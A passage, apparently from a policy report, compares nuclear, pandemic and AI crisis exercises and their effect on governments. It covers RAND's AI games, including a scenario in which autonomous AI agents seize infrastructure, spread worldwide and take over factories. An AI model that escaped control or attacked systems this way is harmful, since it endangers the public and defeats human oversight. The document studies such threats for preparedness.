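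Schelling had also conceived the Berlin game, which ended near the status quo. Differences in design may explain much of the contrast. In 1961 the teams invented their own strategies, whereas in 1983 Blue had to use existing NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war. Proud Prophet therefore tested those plans, and they failed. This is an argument for having players in AI emergency exercises use their government's actual response plan, once it has one.

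The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted after-action report. According to one unredacted line, signals that seem simple and clear to one side are hard for the other to understand, even in a game. Both sides in this game were American, so real adversaries would presumably find each other's signals even harder to understand.

Bracken says that immediately after the game, Weinberger and Vessey threw out many strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of a game leading to a change in policy, and the link was direct because the players included the people who could make the change. However, the redacted report does not contain the findings, and the main witnesses worked on the game. NATO's exercise that November, Able Archer 83, still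 ended in escalating nuclear strikes. This suggests that the change was narrower or slower than Bracken's account implies, although Weinberger could not have rewritten alliance doctrine alone in a few months.

Karber also concludes that the Soviets would have answered limited nuclear strikes with massive retaliation instead of accepting a ceasefire. The game cannot support that conclusion, because its Red team worked from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. It could show that American assumptions about Moscow contradicted each other, but only Soviet players or documents could show which were right.

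Cases like these show that a game can influence policy, but not how often this happens, because few people write histories of games that didn't change what their players did. The participant whom WGBH interviewed spoke of "many, many games", and only a handful have become well known. Calculating a success rate would require a list of all the games a government played over some period, with what its officials did after each one. The Hoover Institution's archive is a start, since it collects the memos and conversations around the games as well as the games themselves.

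### Rivals at The Hague, and after

In March 2014 leaders from 53 countries met in The Hague for the Nuclear Security Summit, where their Dutch hosts had them play through a terrorist plot to attack a Western city with a "dirty bomb". The leaders answered a series of questions as the story went on. According to Fox News' *Obama reportedly plays nuclear war game with world leaders at summit*, The Telegraph reported that Angela Merkel did not want to play and that Obama overrode her. Some leaders were uneasy about taking part without their civil servants, though a spokesperson said they had warmed to it by the end. In The Independent's *War games in The Hague*, a British official found it reassuring that the leaders had taken the right decisions and stopped the terrorists from making a bomb.

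This exercise brought rival national leaders together but was badly suited to teaching them about each other. The questions were multiple choice and had correct answers, which the organisers must have chosen. According to the NZ Herald, the leaders answered anonymously on touch screens, so Obama could not see what Xi had picked. They could learn about each other only from the accompanying discussion. American officials told the newspaper that the purpose was to scare leaders into taking the security of nuclear materials seriously, and anonymous answers work well for that.

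It is hard to find anything that changed because of the session. At the summit 35 countries pledged to write international guidelines on nuclear security into national law and open their procedures to independent scrutiny, but the Associated Press (2014) noted that Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. Governments usually negotiate such pledges before their leaders arrive, so neither the signatures nor the absences should be attributed to the game. In CSIS's *Press Briefing Nuclear Security Summit* (2016), a speaker at the Washington think tank saw progress in the leaders' agreeing to play at all, because four years earlier, in 2010, the organisers could not get other countries even to listen to a briefing on the threat. On that reading the game resulted from growing cooperation rather than causing it.

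The crisis over Ukraine then disrupted this cooperation. The United States and Russia both still backed the joint conclusions at the 2014 summit, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Agree on Nuclear Terrorism*. By mid-October, Russia had told the United States that it would not help prepare the next summit, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* reports that Russia was the only one of the 53 countries to skip the planning session. Before the 2016 summit, an American official described the two countries' remaining joint work on nuclear security as limited, according to the Arms Control Association.

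Kingston Reif, an analyst at that association, told RFE/RL that the Russians now believed they could do this work alone and probably resented having American representatives in Russia. The Americans and Russians in these programmes had worked together at real sites, which should build stronger ties than a weekend game, but their governments still wound down most of the joint work. The officials' contacts with each other did not give them the power to keep a programme going once their leaders had turned against it.

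Two other sets of exercises would make a fairer test of whether contacts last. The United States and Russia jointly led the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership whose members exercise together, and former officials from India and Pakistan have played crisis simulations with each other. Somebody would have to ask the players years later whom they still called and whether it made any difference. Miller's list of nuclear hotlines includes one that India and Pakistan agreed on in 2004, but showing that a simulation helped bring it about would require a document or a witness connecting the two, as with the Moscow–Washington line.

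Organisers are rarely well placed to judge whether their own exercises worked. @tomic 2014, an international tabletop exercise on nuclear terrorism, was held in Maastricht on 18–20 February 2014 as a side event to the Nuclear Security Summit. It aimed to promote cooperation between countries and expert communities. Four days after it ended, *Nuclear Security Summit Side Event @tomic 2014 Successfully Concluded* (2014), a notice from the UN research institute UNICRI, announced that the exercise had achieved this aim.

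### When an exercise looks like an attack

On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Somebody had mistakenly transmitted a recorded exercise scenario beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air-defence command. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to an American diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

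In 1983 the worry was that an adversary might misread an exercise. Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise for practising the release of nuclear weapons. In its scenario, published by the National Security Archive, a limited nuclear attack by "Blue" fails to stop "Orange", and NATO commanders escalate until almost nothing is left to destroy. Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures during the exercise.

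Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. According to the subtitle of the Archive's book on the exercise, it "almost triggered nuclear war", and Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, introduces the declassified papers as evidence of "the last paroxysm" of the Cold War. Other historians doubt that Soviet leaders were ever seriously afraid. American intelligence reviewers later concluded that some leaders may have feared that the exercise concealed preparations for an attack, but could not tell how deep the concern went. The readiness measures don't settle the matter, because a careful general might order them during any large exercise near his border. Records of what Soviet leaders said to each other at the time would be much better evidence.

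Even on the mildest interpretation, the episode is a reason to tell rivals about an exercise in advance, though few alliances would let a rival watch them rehearse the release of nuclear weapons.

AI tools could make it more likely that people mistake an exercise for a real attack, as happened in 1979. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical chain in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost at some point, an officer sees three consistent reports that all come from one invented event. In October 2026 the US Army reported that one of its corps had tested such tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, though it reported no such accident. Eurasia Review recommends labels that survive every summary and export, and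 trials in which organisers remove a label to see what happens.

The same danger would arise if two governments rehearsed over their real incident channel. A duty officer who missed the exercise marking could report an invented attack to ministers as real. An officer who had handled several exercise messages could mistake a real warning for part of the exercise. The two sides would need an agreed phrase to open and close every exercise message, and a second way to check whether a message is real, such as calling back a known number.

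## Pandemic exercises and the test of COVID-19

COVID-19 gave pandemic exercises a real test. We can't check how well Proud Prophet prepared Weinberger, because the nuclear war he rehearsed in it has never happened. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. About ten weeks earlier, fifteen people in a New York hotel, including the head of China's disease-control centre, had played through a fictional coronavirus pandemic.

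That exercise, Event 201, was the last of four by an overlapping group of American biosecurity researchers. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, worked on all of them. Only two included decision-makers from more than one country.

| Exercise | Who played | Outbreak | Deaths in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Former US officials, a serving US governor, journalists | Smallpox attack on the US | 1,000 by the end |
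| Atlantic Storm, January 2005 | A former US secretary of state and 11 European politicians and diplomats | Smallpox attack on six cities | Accounts differ |
| Clade X, May 2018 | Americans, nearly all former officials | Engineered virus | 150 million by the end |
| Event 201, October 2019 | 15 people from business, government and public health in several countries | Natural coronavirus | 65 million after 18 months |

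### Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm

In Dark Winter, former officials played the US National Security Council, and former senator Sam Nunn played the president. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, working reporters questioned Nunn at a mock press conference, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself.

The script for *Dark Winter* (2001), by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, covers three meetings. At the first, the players learned of 20 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine. In the script, Keating promised a dose to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours, which would have used more than a quarter of the supply. By the third meeting, thirteen days later in the story, the vaccine had run out and 16,000 people had caught the disease. A briefer then projected a million deaths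 by early February.

The designers got the million deaths by assuming that each round of infection would multiply total cases by ten, from 3,000 to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million, and that a third of cases would be fatal. If the total had only tripled each round, there would have been 81,000 cases and 27,000 deaths. A note in the script calls the numbers highly speculative, but players told to expect a million deaths will consider harsher measures than players told to expect 27,000. Designers of AI exercises make a similar choice when they decide how fast a rogue agent spreads.

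Foreign governments appeared only in documents. One memo told the secretary of state that Russia, France and Nigeria wanted American vaccine, and another told the CIA director that Chinese leaders had met to discuss the outbreak. Americans wrote both memos, so, as in Proud Prophet, the game could show only where the American system would fail. For example, CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* reports that Keating warned that the governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies".

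*Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) connects Dark Winter with the surge in American biodefence spending that followed. But as with the hotline, a real scare came soon after the game and explains the policy at least as well. Somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001, and Congress would presumably have paid for defences anyway. The government had also ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine before the exercise. The same article reports that the United States still had not learned Dark Winter's lessons by the Ebola crisis of 2014–16.

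Atlantic Storm was a joint exercise among friendly countries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* records that current and former officials from each country played its leader. Madeleine Albright played the American president, and Jerzy Buzek, Poland's prime minister in 2001, played the Polish prime minister. The exercise lasted seven hours and cost $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox Exercise Poses Big Question* (2005).

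The leaders struggled to agree. CIDRAP News' *Smallpox exercise shows shortages of vaccine* (2005) reports that Turkey, which could vaccinate about 1 per cent of its people, demanded doses from its NATO partners. Albright answered that Americans objected to helping countries that had not backed them in Iraq. American scientists wanted to dilute the vaccine to stretch it, but the Europeans refused. The leaders begged each other not to close borders, but Germany and the Netherlands then closed theirs. They agreed that the WHO should lead the response, although its former head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, warned that its budget was about that of a medium-sized English hospital.

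CIDRAP News, citing the Washington Post, gives the final toll as 45,000 deaths in the United States and millions worldwide. *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post attack* gives nearly 90,000, which may be the toll at an earlier point in the scenario.

According to *Take-home lessons of Atlantic Storm*, one of the organisers' first conclusions was that nobody could tell whether existing treaties obliged governments to help an ally after such an attack. An exercise with only American players could also have raised that question, but it would probably have missed the dispute over diluting smallpox vaccine, because Americans would not have thought to object.

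### Clade X and Event 201

Clade X again had only American players. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* lists players in roles close to jobs they had held, such as Julie Gerberding, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as CDC director. Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary, as she had in Dark Winter seventeen years before. Such experience makes play realistic, but it also meant that a small group rehearsed repeatedly while most of the officials who would face the next pandemic did not.

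Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) describes the exercise meeting by meeting. In the scenario, a new virus appeared in Germany and Venezuela, and investigators traced it to a group that wanted to reduce the world's population. The players argued against travel bans. The United States sent about 4,500 soldiers to Jordan, and many of them died of the disease. The players also debated who should get the first vaccine and whether to share it with countries that could not make their own.

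Published death tolls for Clade X run from 3 million to 900 million because they describe different moments:

- Global Health NOW's 3.1 million is the worldwide count in mid-September, five months after the first cases.
- The 150 million is the count at the end. The organisers' own release, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), puts this "within a year", whereas a Business Insider article that ScienceAlert reprinted puts it at 20 months.
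- The 900 million never happened in the scenario. Eric Toner, who designed the exercise, gave it as the possible toll if attempts at a vaccine kept failing, and some headlines turned it into the result.

The organisers made six recommendations to the United States. The most specific was to develop the ability to make vaccines for new pathogens within months instead of years. The organisers then briefed congressional staff, the CDC and a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes a later replay whose players included members of Congress Susan Brooks and Ami Bera.

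Event 201 was shorter, at three and a half hours, and more international. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*, the players included George Gao, the director-general of China's CDC, and Stephen Redd, a deputy director of the US CDC. Others came from Singapore's central bank, Lufthansa, Marriott and Johnson & Johnson. The players acted as advisers on a global response and did not represent governments with opposing interests. In the scenario, a coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people in Brazil, cases doubled every week, and 65 million people had died by the eighteenth month.

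The participants were nearly ideal for rehearsing COVID-19, but the scenario was poorly suited to it. The fictional virus started in Brazil and reached China by air, so no one had reason to ask Gao what his government would tell others about an outbreak at home, and how soon. Clade X had come closer to that question because its scenario included Venezuelan authorities who denied their outbreak, but no Venezuelan was there to explain why a government might do so.

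### What governments did in 2020

It would be unfair to judge Event 201 by whether governments followed its advice, because they had so little time to do so. A footnote to its seven recommendations shows that its writers were still consulting sources on 5 December 2019, less than four weeks before the WHO heard about the outbreak in Wuhan. No government could have built an international vaccine stockpile or signed contracts with shipping companies in that time. The earlier exercises are a fairer test of whether governments follow such advice, because governments had between twenty months and eighteen years to act on them.

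The exercises were better at predicting what governments would do than at changing it. Gerberding had called travel bans "not effective, impractical and potentially harmful" in Clade X, and Event 201's organisers wanted travel and trade to continue. On 31 January 2020 President Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, and by the end of March most governments had restricted their borders. Dark Winter featured a fictional governor of Texas who stopped traffic from Oklahoma, and in March 2020 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered drivers arriving from Louisiana into quarantine.

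The advice on travel may have been wrong in some cases. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few COVID-19 deaths that year. Experts can leave an exercise in agreement and still be mistaken, and if all governments had expected borders to stay open, that expectation might have been harmful.

Vaccines were developed much faster than the scenarios had assumed. Event 201's designers had ruled out a vaccine in the first year, but Britain approved one on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Clade X's organisers had called for this kind of speed, but it owed more to years of research and enormous public spending than to their recommendation. Distribution was unequal, much as Atlantic Storm had suggested. In January 2021 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that people in at least 49 richer countries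 had received 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given out 25 doses in total.

The designers also overestimated deaths. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* called Event 201's figure of 65 million "likely far too high" for a real coronavirus. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

### Contacts made at the table

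Event 201 brought together a serving Chinese health official and a serving American one shortly before their countries needed to talk. The organisers' account ends with the recommendations, so it does not cover whether any of the fifteen players called each other in January. Even a record of a call with Gao, the Chinese official, would not by itself show that the exercise led to it. He had earned his doctorate at Oxford and worked there and at Harvard, so he had foreign colleagues to call long before the exercise.

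Gao spoke to the American CDC in early January 2020. According to American officials, the call was with its director, Robert Redfield, who had not played in the exercise. Redfield offered to send experts, but Americans did not enter China until a WHO mission in February. Redfield was able to reach Gao, but Gao lacked the authority to accept the offer, and knowing Redd better would not have given it to him.

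Atlantic Storm grew partly out of the Transatlantic Biosecurity Network, whose American, Canadian and European members had been meeting since 2002. One member, Anders Tegnell, watched the exercise. Fifteen years later, as Sweden's state epidemiologist, he kept primary schools and restaurants open while neighbouring countries closed theirs. Whether or not he was right, years of meetings and a shared exercise had not produced a common policy. They might have made it easier for him to explain the Swedish policy to colleagues abroad, but that benefit is smaller and much harder to trace.

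### The British record

Britain has the best-documented case of officials finding a weakness in an exercise and not fixing it. In February 2016, health officials took part in Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that had spread through South Korean hospitals the year before. Their follow-up actions included a plan weighing quarantine against self-isolation and a briefing on South Korea's response. In October, about 950 people from national and local government spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that British plans and capabilities could not cope with such a pandemic, and listed 22 lessons.

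The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, assumed that a new virus would inevitably spread, so planners worked on coping with the deaths and gave little thought to preventing them. By June 2020 the government had fully acted on only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning.

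Cygnus and Alice failed in different ways. Cygnus showed that the influenza plan was inadequate, but its players had little reason to ask whether influenza was the right disease to plan for. Alice addressed the right kind of disease three years and ten months before the outbreak in Wuhan, but too few people who controlled money or staff were accountable for the follow-up. Everyone in both exercises worked for British institutions. Alice's participants listed mass contact tracing in South Korea among the briefings to request, whereas a South Korean official in the room could have described it from experience.

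Secrecy made the exercises' lessons easier to neglect. The government published the Cygnus report only in October 2020, after a leak, and the Alice report came out a year later, after a doctor fought for its release under freedom-of-information law. The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months. The government ran a national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

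### Exercises that fed an institution or a procedure

South Korea held its own exercise shortly before the pandemic, and it appears to have helped within weeks. Reuters reported in March 2020 that about two dozen South Korean infectious-disease specialists had met in December to work through a hypothetical case in which a family fell ill with an unknown pneumonia after visiting China. They devised a method for identifying the pathogen and accompanying tests, then used both when the first real patient appeared in January. The exercise involved only one country and no ministers, was not livestreamed, and had the specialists work on a narrow technical question whose answer they would need themselves.

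The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has instead focused on institutions. Since 2019 it has run biological exercises with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of ministers and security experts. Nineteen senior leaders and experts from several continents took part in the 2021 exercise. In its fictional scenario, terrorists released an engineered monkeypox virus and 271 million people died. NTI's recommendations included a new international body to reduce the risks from biotechnology. Such a body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, began work in Geneva in 2024. It helps companies screen orders for synthetic DNA so that they do not sell dangerous sequences to the wrong buyer.

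NTI was already developing its proposal on DNA orders before the 2021 exercise in Munich. The exercise was probably more useful for recruiting supporters than for producing the idea, since a minister who has just failed to contain a simulated engineered virus will listen more patiently to such a proposal.

The WHO's Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, was the most closely tied to a working procedure. Over two days, more than 15 countries and 20 regional and international organisations responded to a fictional virus from their own emergency centres. The exercise tested the Global Health Emergency Corps, which the WHO set up after COVID-19 to connect national emergency leaders and send staff where they are needed in a crisis. Serving officials therefore practised with the people and systems they would use in a real emergency. Neither the United States nor China took part, so Polaris could not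 test their relationship, which had mattered most in January 2020.

### The price of playing in public

Within weeks of the Wuhan outbreak, people were asking whether Event 201 had predicted it. In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), dated 24 January, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that the scenario was not a prediction and that its inputs did not resemble the new virus. A sequel to the conspiracy film *Plandemic*, released that August, still presented Event 201 as evidence that powerful people had planned the pandemic. The Center's pages on all four exercises now open with a notice that the scenario is fictional.

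The designers modelled their virus largely on SARS because coronaviruses were an obvious danger, and a good scenario is one that might come true, so the coincidence was less strange than it looks. NTI faced the same problem in 2022, because its 2021 scenario had dated a fictional monkeypox attack to May 2022, the month a real outbreak came to the world's attention.

Showing only part of Event 201 live may have added to suspicion. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019), online viewers were to see the news clips and briefings live but not the players' discussion, which the Center posted afterwards. Yet one of the exercise's four discussions was about communication, and one of its seven recommendations was about fighting misinformation.

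The harm could be greater for AI exercises, because a hostile government might tell the same story as the film-makers and use its intelligence services to spread it. If American and European officials publicly rehearsed an AI agent's attack on Chinese banks and such an attack then happened, Beijing would have reason to ask what they had known. The British record is evidence against the obvious remedy of holding exercises in secret. Organisers could instead give the scenario and its assumptions to other governments beforehand, and publish the full discussion and the report together.

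### How far a pandemic resembles an AI emergency

A pandemic and an AI emergency can both harm every country at once and develop faster than governments normally act. This gives even rivals a reason to cooperate. But an AI emergency could move faster than a pandemic. In Event 201, cases doubled every week, so a thousandfold increase took ten weeks, enough time for several summits. If an AI agent's copies doubled every hour, the same increase would take ten hours. The emergency might be over, or out of control, before ministers first met, even if they had done well in a pandemic exercise.

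Laboratories could identify the COVID-19 virus within days of getting samples, and no government had to explain releasing it. In an AI emergency, the first reports may not show whether an attacker, a careless company or the system itself is responsible. Dark Winter and Clade X resemble such an emergency more than COVID-19 did, because both involved a deliberate release by a culprit who was unknown at first. In Dark Winter, a defector blamed Iraq without forensic evidence, and the players had to decide how certain they needed to be before retaliating. Players in an AI exercise would face almost the same question.

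Whether naming a culprit divides countries depends on who it is. In Atlantic Storm, a terrorist group claimed responsibility at the start, and naming it did not divide the participants because it was their common enemy. In the COVID-19 pandemic, blame pointed at a government. After Australia called in April 2020 for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origin, China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine.

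Information is also harder to share in an AI emergency. A virus's genome has little commercial value to the country that finds it, and Chinese scientists put the COVID-19 virus's online. The AI equivalent might be the logs or internal workings of a company's best model, which the company and its government would both want to protect. Governments could quarrel over computing power, or over AI tools that find and repair the security holes an agent is using, as the players in Atlantic Storm did over vaccine.

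Biological scenarios that involve AI combine both problems, and RAND has used an AI-generated virus in one of its crisis games. Clade X, whose terrorists included a parainfluenza researcher, could become such a scenario with few changes. If an AI model replaced some of the researcher's expertise, the company behind the model would become a necessary player, because it might hold the only record of what the terrorists asked and could cut off others asking the same thing. The health ministries would still have their laboratories and the WHO, but they would also need a contact at the company and a government willing to let foreigners talk to it. The designers would also have to be careful with detail. Toner refused to explain how Clade X's terrorists could have made their virus, because he did not want to publish a recipe.

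Health ministries can also rehearse an existing rule in the International Health Regulations, under which governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. An annex lists the questions they should use to decide. Governments have sometimes notified the WHO late, and exercises like Polaris can show where the delay arises. For AI incidents, the United States and China would have to write such questions before they could rehearse using them.

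## AI crisis games run with officials since 2023

Officials have begun rehearsing AI emergencies, though rival governments have not settled when they should warn each other. Much of the published record comes from RAND, whose researchers built Cold War games in the 1950s, and from its European branch. Both use "The Day After", a format RAND developed in the early 1990s to study nuclear weapons.

### The "Day After" method

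The US Air Force sponsored the original exercises, which explored what Washington should do as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe how groups of 6 to 12 people met as advisers to an imaginary president. The meetings imitated those of the National Security Council, where an American president's senior advisers discuss security. Each group worked through three steps and wrote the president a memo after each one:

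1. On "the day of", the crisis breaks. For example, a hostile country brandishes its first nuclear weapons, and the players advise on a response.
2. On "the day after", somebody has used a nuclear weapon, and the players advise again.
3. On "the day before", play returns to a point months or years before the crisis. The players decide which policies could have prevented it or limited the harm.

The third step turns the story into a list of things to do now. For example, an official who has just learned that the country has no backup payment system will probably ask for one.

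Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided wargame, with one team as the United States and another as the new nuclear power. They decided against it because each game might develop differently, making the results hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the researchers from watching the players. RAND's AI exercises also put all the players on one side, and the organisers write the second turn in advance, so these are tabletops, although RAND often calls them games. Foreign governments in these exercises are scripted and cannot react to the players.

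The four nuclear series had 239 participants, counting each person once. RAND staff made up 39 of them, and 27 of the 79 participants in the series on Korea. Millot and colleagues did not claim that their findings had statistical weight, but they believed they had found the schools of thought that would dominate the coming debate in Washington. One of these was "virtual abolition", under which the nuclear powers would give up all but a handful of their weapons, but the United States still has thousands. Players can come to like an idea in an afternoon that no government then adopts, so the method is better at producing options than at predicting which one a government will choose.

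RAND soon applied the method to computer attacks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises in which senior security officials worked through a crisis with people from telecommunications and information-systems companies. The case for inviting companies is even stronger in AI emergencies, since a company may have built the system causing the trouble.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND's current series, Infinite Potential, deals with crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The organisers expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in reaction to one crisis after another rather than in advance, and they want it to have plans ready.

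*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 players that need no preparation. The players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who meet under the national security adviser to prepare advice for the president. A facilitator plays the adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present one.

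In each turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and news. The players ask questions, discuss their goals, consider options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. Notetakers record the discussion. After the second turn, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Only some sessions include the old third step, a return to a time before the crisis, which RAND calls "backcasting". In the others, RAND's analysts use the notes to work out what the government should have prepared.

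RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In turn one, a cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in turn two, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

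The players' response in turn one depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

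The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This may be the most useful idea from the four runs for AI emergencies, because a government can take such steps in the first hours without accusing anybody.

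Players in all four runs also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. But they asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was under attack. These aims could easily conflict. If Washington put forces on alert to deter opportunists, Beijing might misread the alert, as Belmora misread Avaria's, just when Washington needed its help. No Chinese players were there to say how they would see such an alert. Players in one run added that the agents would probably have got into the telephone and data networks, so any channel would need equipment the agents could not reach.

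The players disagreed on other points. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, but others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed to recover. Proposals for fighting the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronics indiscriminately.

By Smith and colleagues' breakdown, 50 people played, of whom 17 were current or former US officials. They were very unevenly spread:

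| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

The third run had one former or current official and nine junior analysts. A conclusion that players reached "in all exercises" therefore comes from one group of officials and three groups made up mostly of researchers. When Smith and colleagues write that a point came up in one or two runs, they do not say which. Knowing whether the eleven officials thought differently from the analysts would be useful, since officials would handle a real attack.

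### The rest of the Infinite Potential series

The other published games cover a wide range of problems, but only some are emergencies, meaning they need decisions within days.

| Scenario or collection | Games | What the players faced |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A Chinese crash programme to build AGI, then an American company's claim to have built it |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A worldwide cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents |
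| Viral Uplift | 10 | A pandemic from an AI-generated virus |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese influence campaign, then attacks on AI infrastructure |
| European games | 17 | Several scenarios, in Europe or about it |
| Synthesis of five scenarios | 26 | Threats to social order, the economy and control over AI |

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, a game in which American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured drastic measures, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players more worried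 about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

The second group wanted a crisis agreement, or "entente," but had no Chinese team to negotiate with. A negotiation would have been instructive because the group would have had to say what the United States would give up and how each side could check that the other was keeping its word.

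Viral Uplift is the largest exercise on a single scenario, with 119 officials, analysts and specialists playing in ten sessions of about twelve people each. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise, in which somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI only helps people who could already make such a weapon or enables others to make one too, and about whether to restrict the AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them.

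Their first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which public health officials have wanted for decades and would want even without AI. The players may have fallen back on a familiar answer because the AI questions were too hard, or they may have sensibly picked a measure that helps against any outbreak, much as the Robot Insurgency players chose steps that would help regardless of the culprit. Early warning would not settle the argument about the models.

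In Societal Warfare, China exploits American anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety, and the campaign ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players in the seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, included former federal officials, academics, RAND researchers and law students, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report. They struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond, and they thought the United States and its allies had no good arrangements for jointly identifying a culprit.

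Another finding in the same report is that hostile messages succeed because the people they target already distrust the government and AI companies. A two-hour discussion among people playing cabinet members can show what the players believed about the American public, but researchers would have to study the public to find out whether they were right.

The two collections contain less detail about individual games. RAND's synthesis draws on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, with scenarios called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. It concerns a period in which people might stop accepting their institutions, the economy might become unstable and humans might lose technical control of AI. RAND's European collection draws on 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026. Some games could appear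 in both collections, so the numbers in the table cannot be added to get a total.

The European label covers both games that RAND held in Europe and games with European scenarios, so it would include a game in Washington where Americans discussed a European energy crisis. The Korean scenario's name likewise doesn't indicate whether any Koreans played.

In autumn 2025 Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series of games, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages 13 to 14 players per run. RAND now claims "hundreds" of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, with international partners among the players. The reports described here cover far fewer. Players from different countries may have played together in some of the others, which would make those games the most interesting for joint crisis management.

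Because the format is short and cheap to run, RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups and see which reactions come up each time. But the two hours include two briefings, two discussions and a review, which leaves players little time to change their minds and none to get to know a foreign counterpart. Atlantic Storm's players had seven hours, long enough for the dispute over diluting vaccine to come out. RAND's format also differs from role-playing games such as Intelligence Rising, in which the players' choices shape years of AI development.

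### FlowGPT in three European countries

The best-documented AI exercises with serving officials outside the United States took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each of the three sessions included 15 to 20 senior officials, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Officials made up a much larger share of the participants than in most runs of Robot Insurgency.

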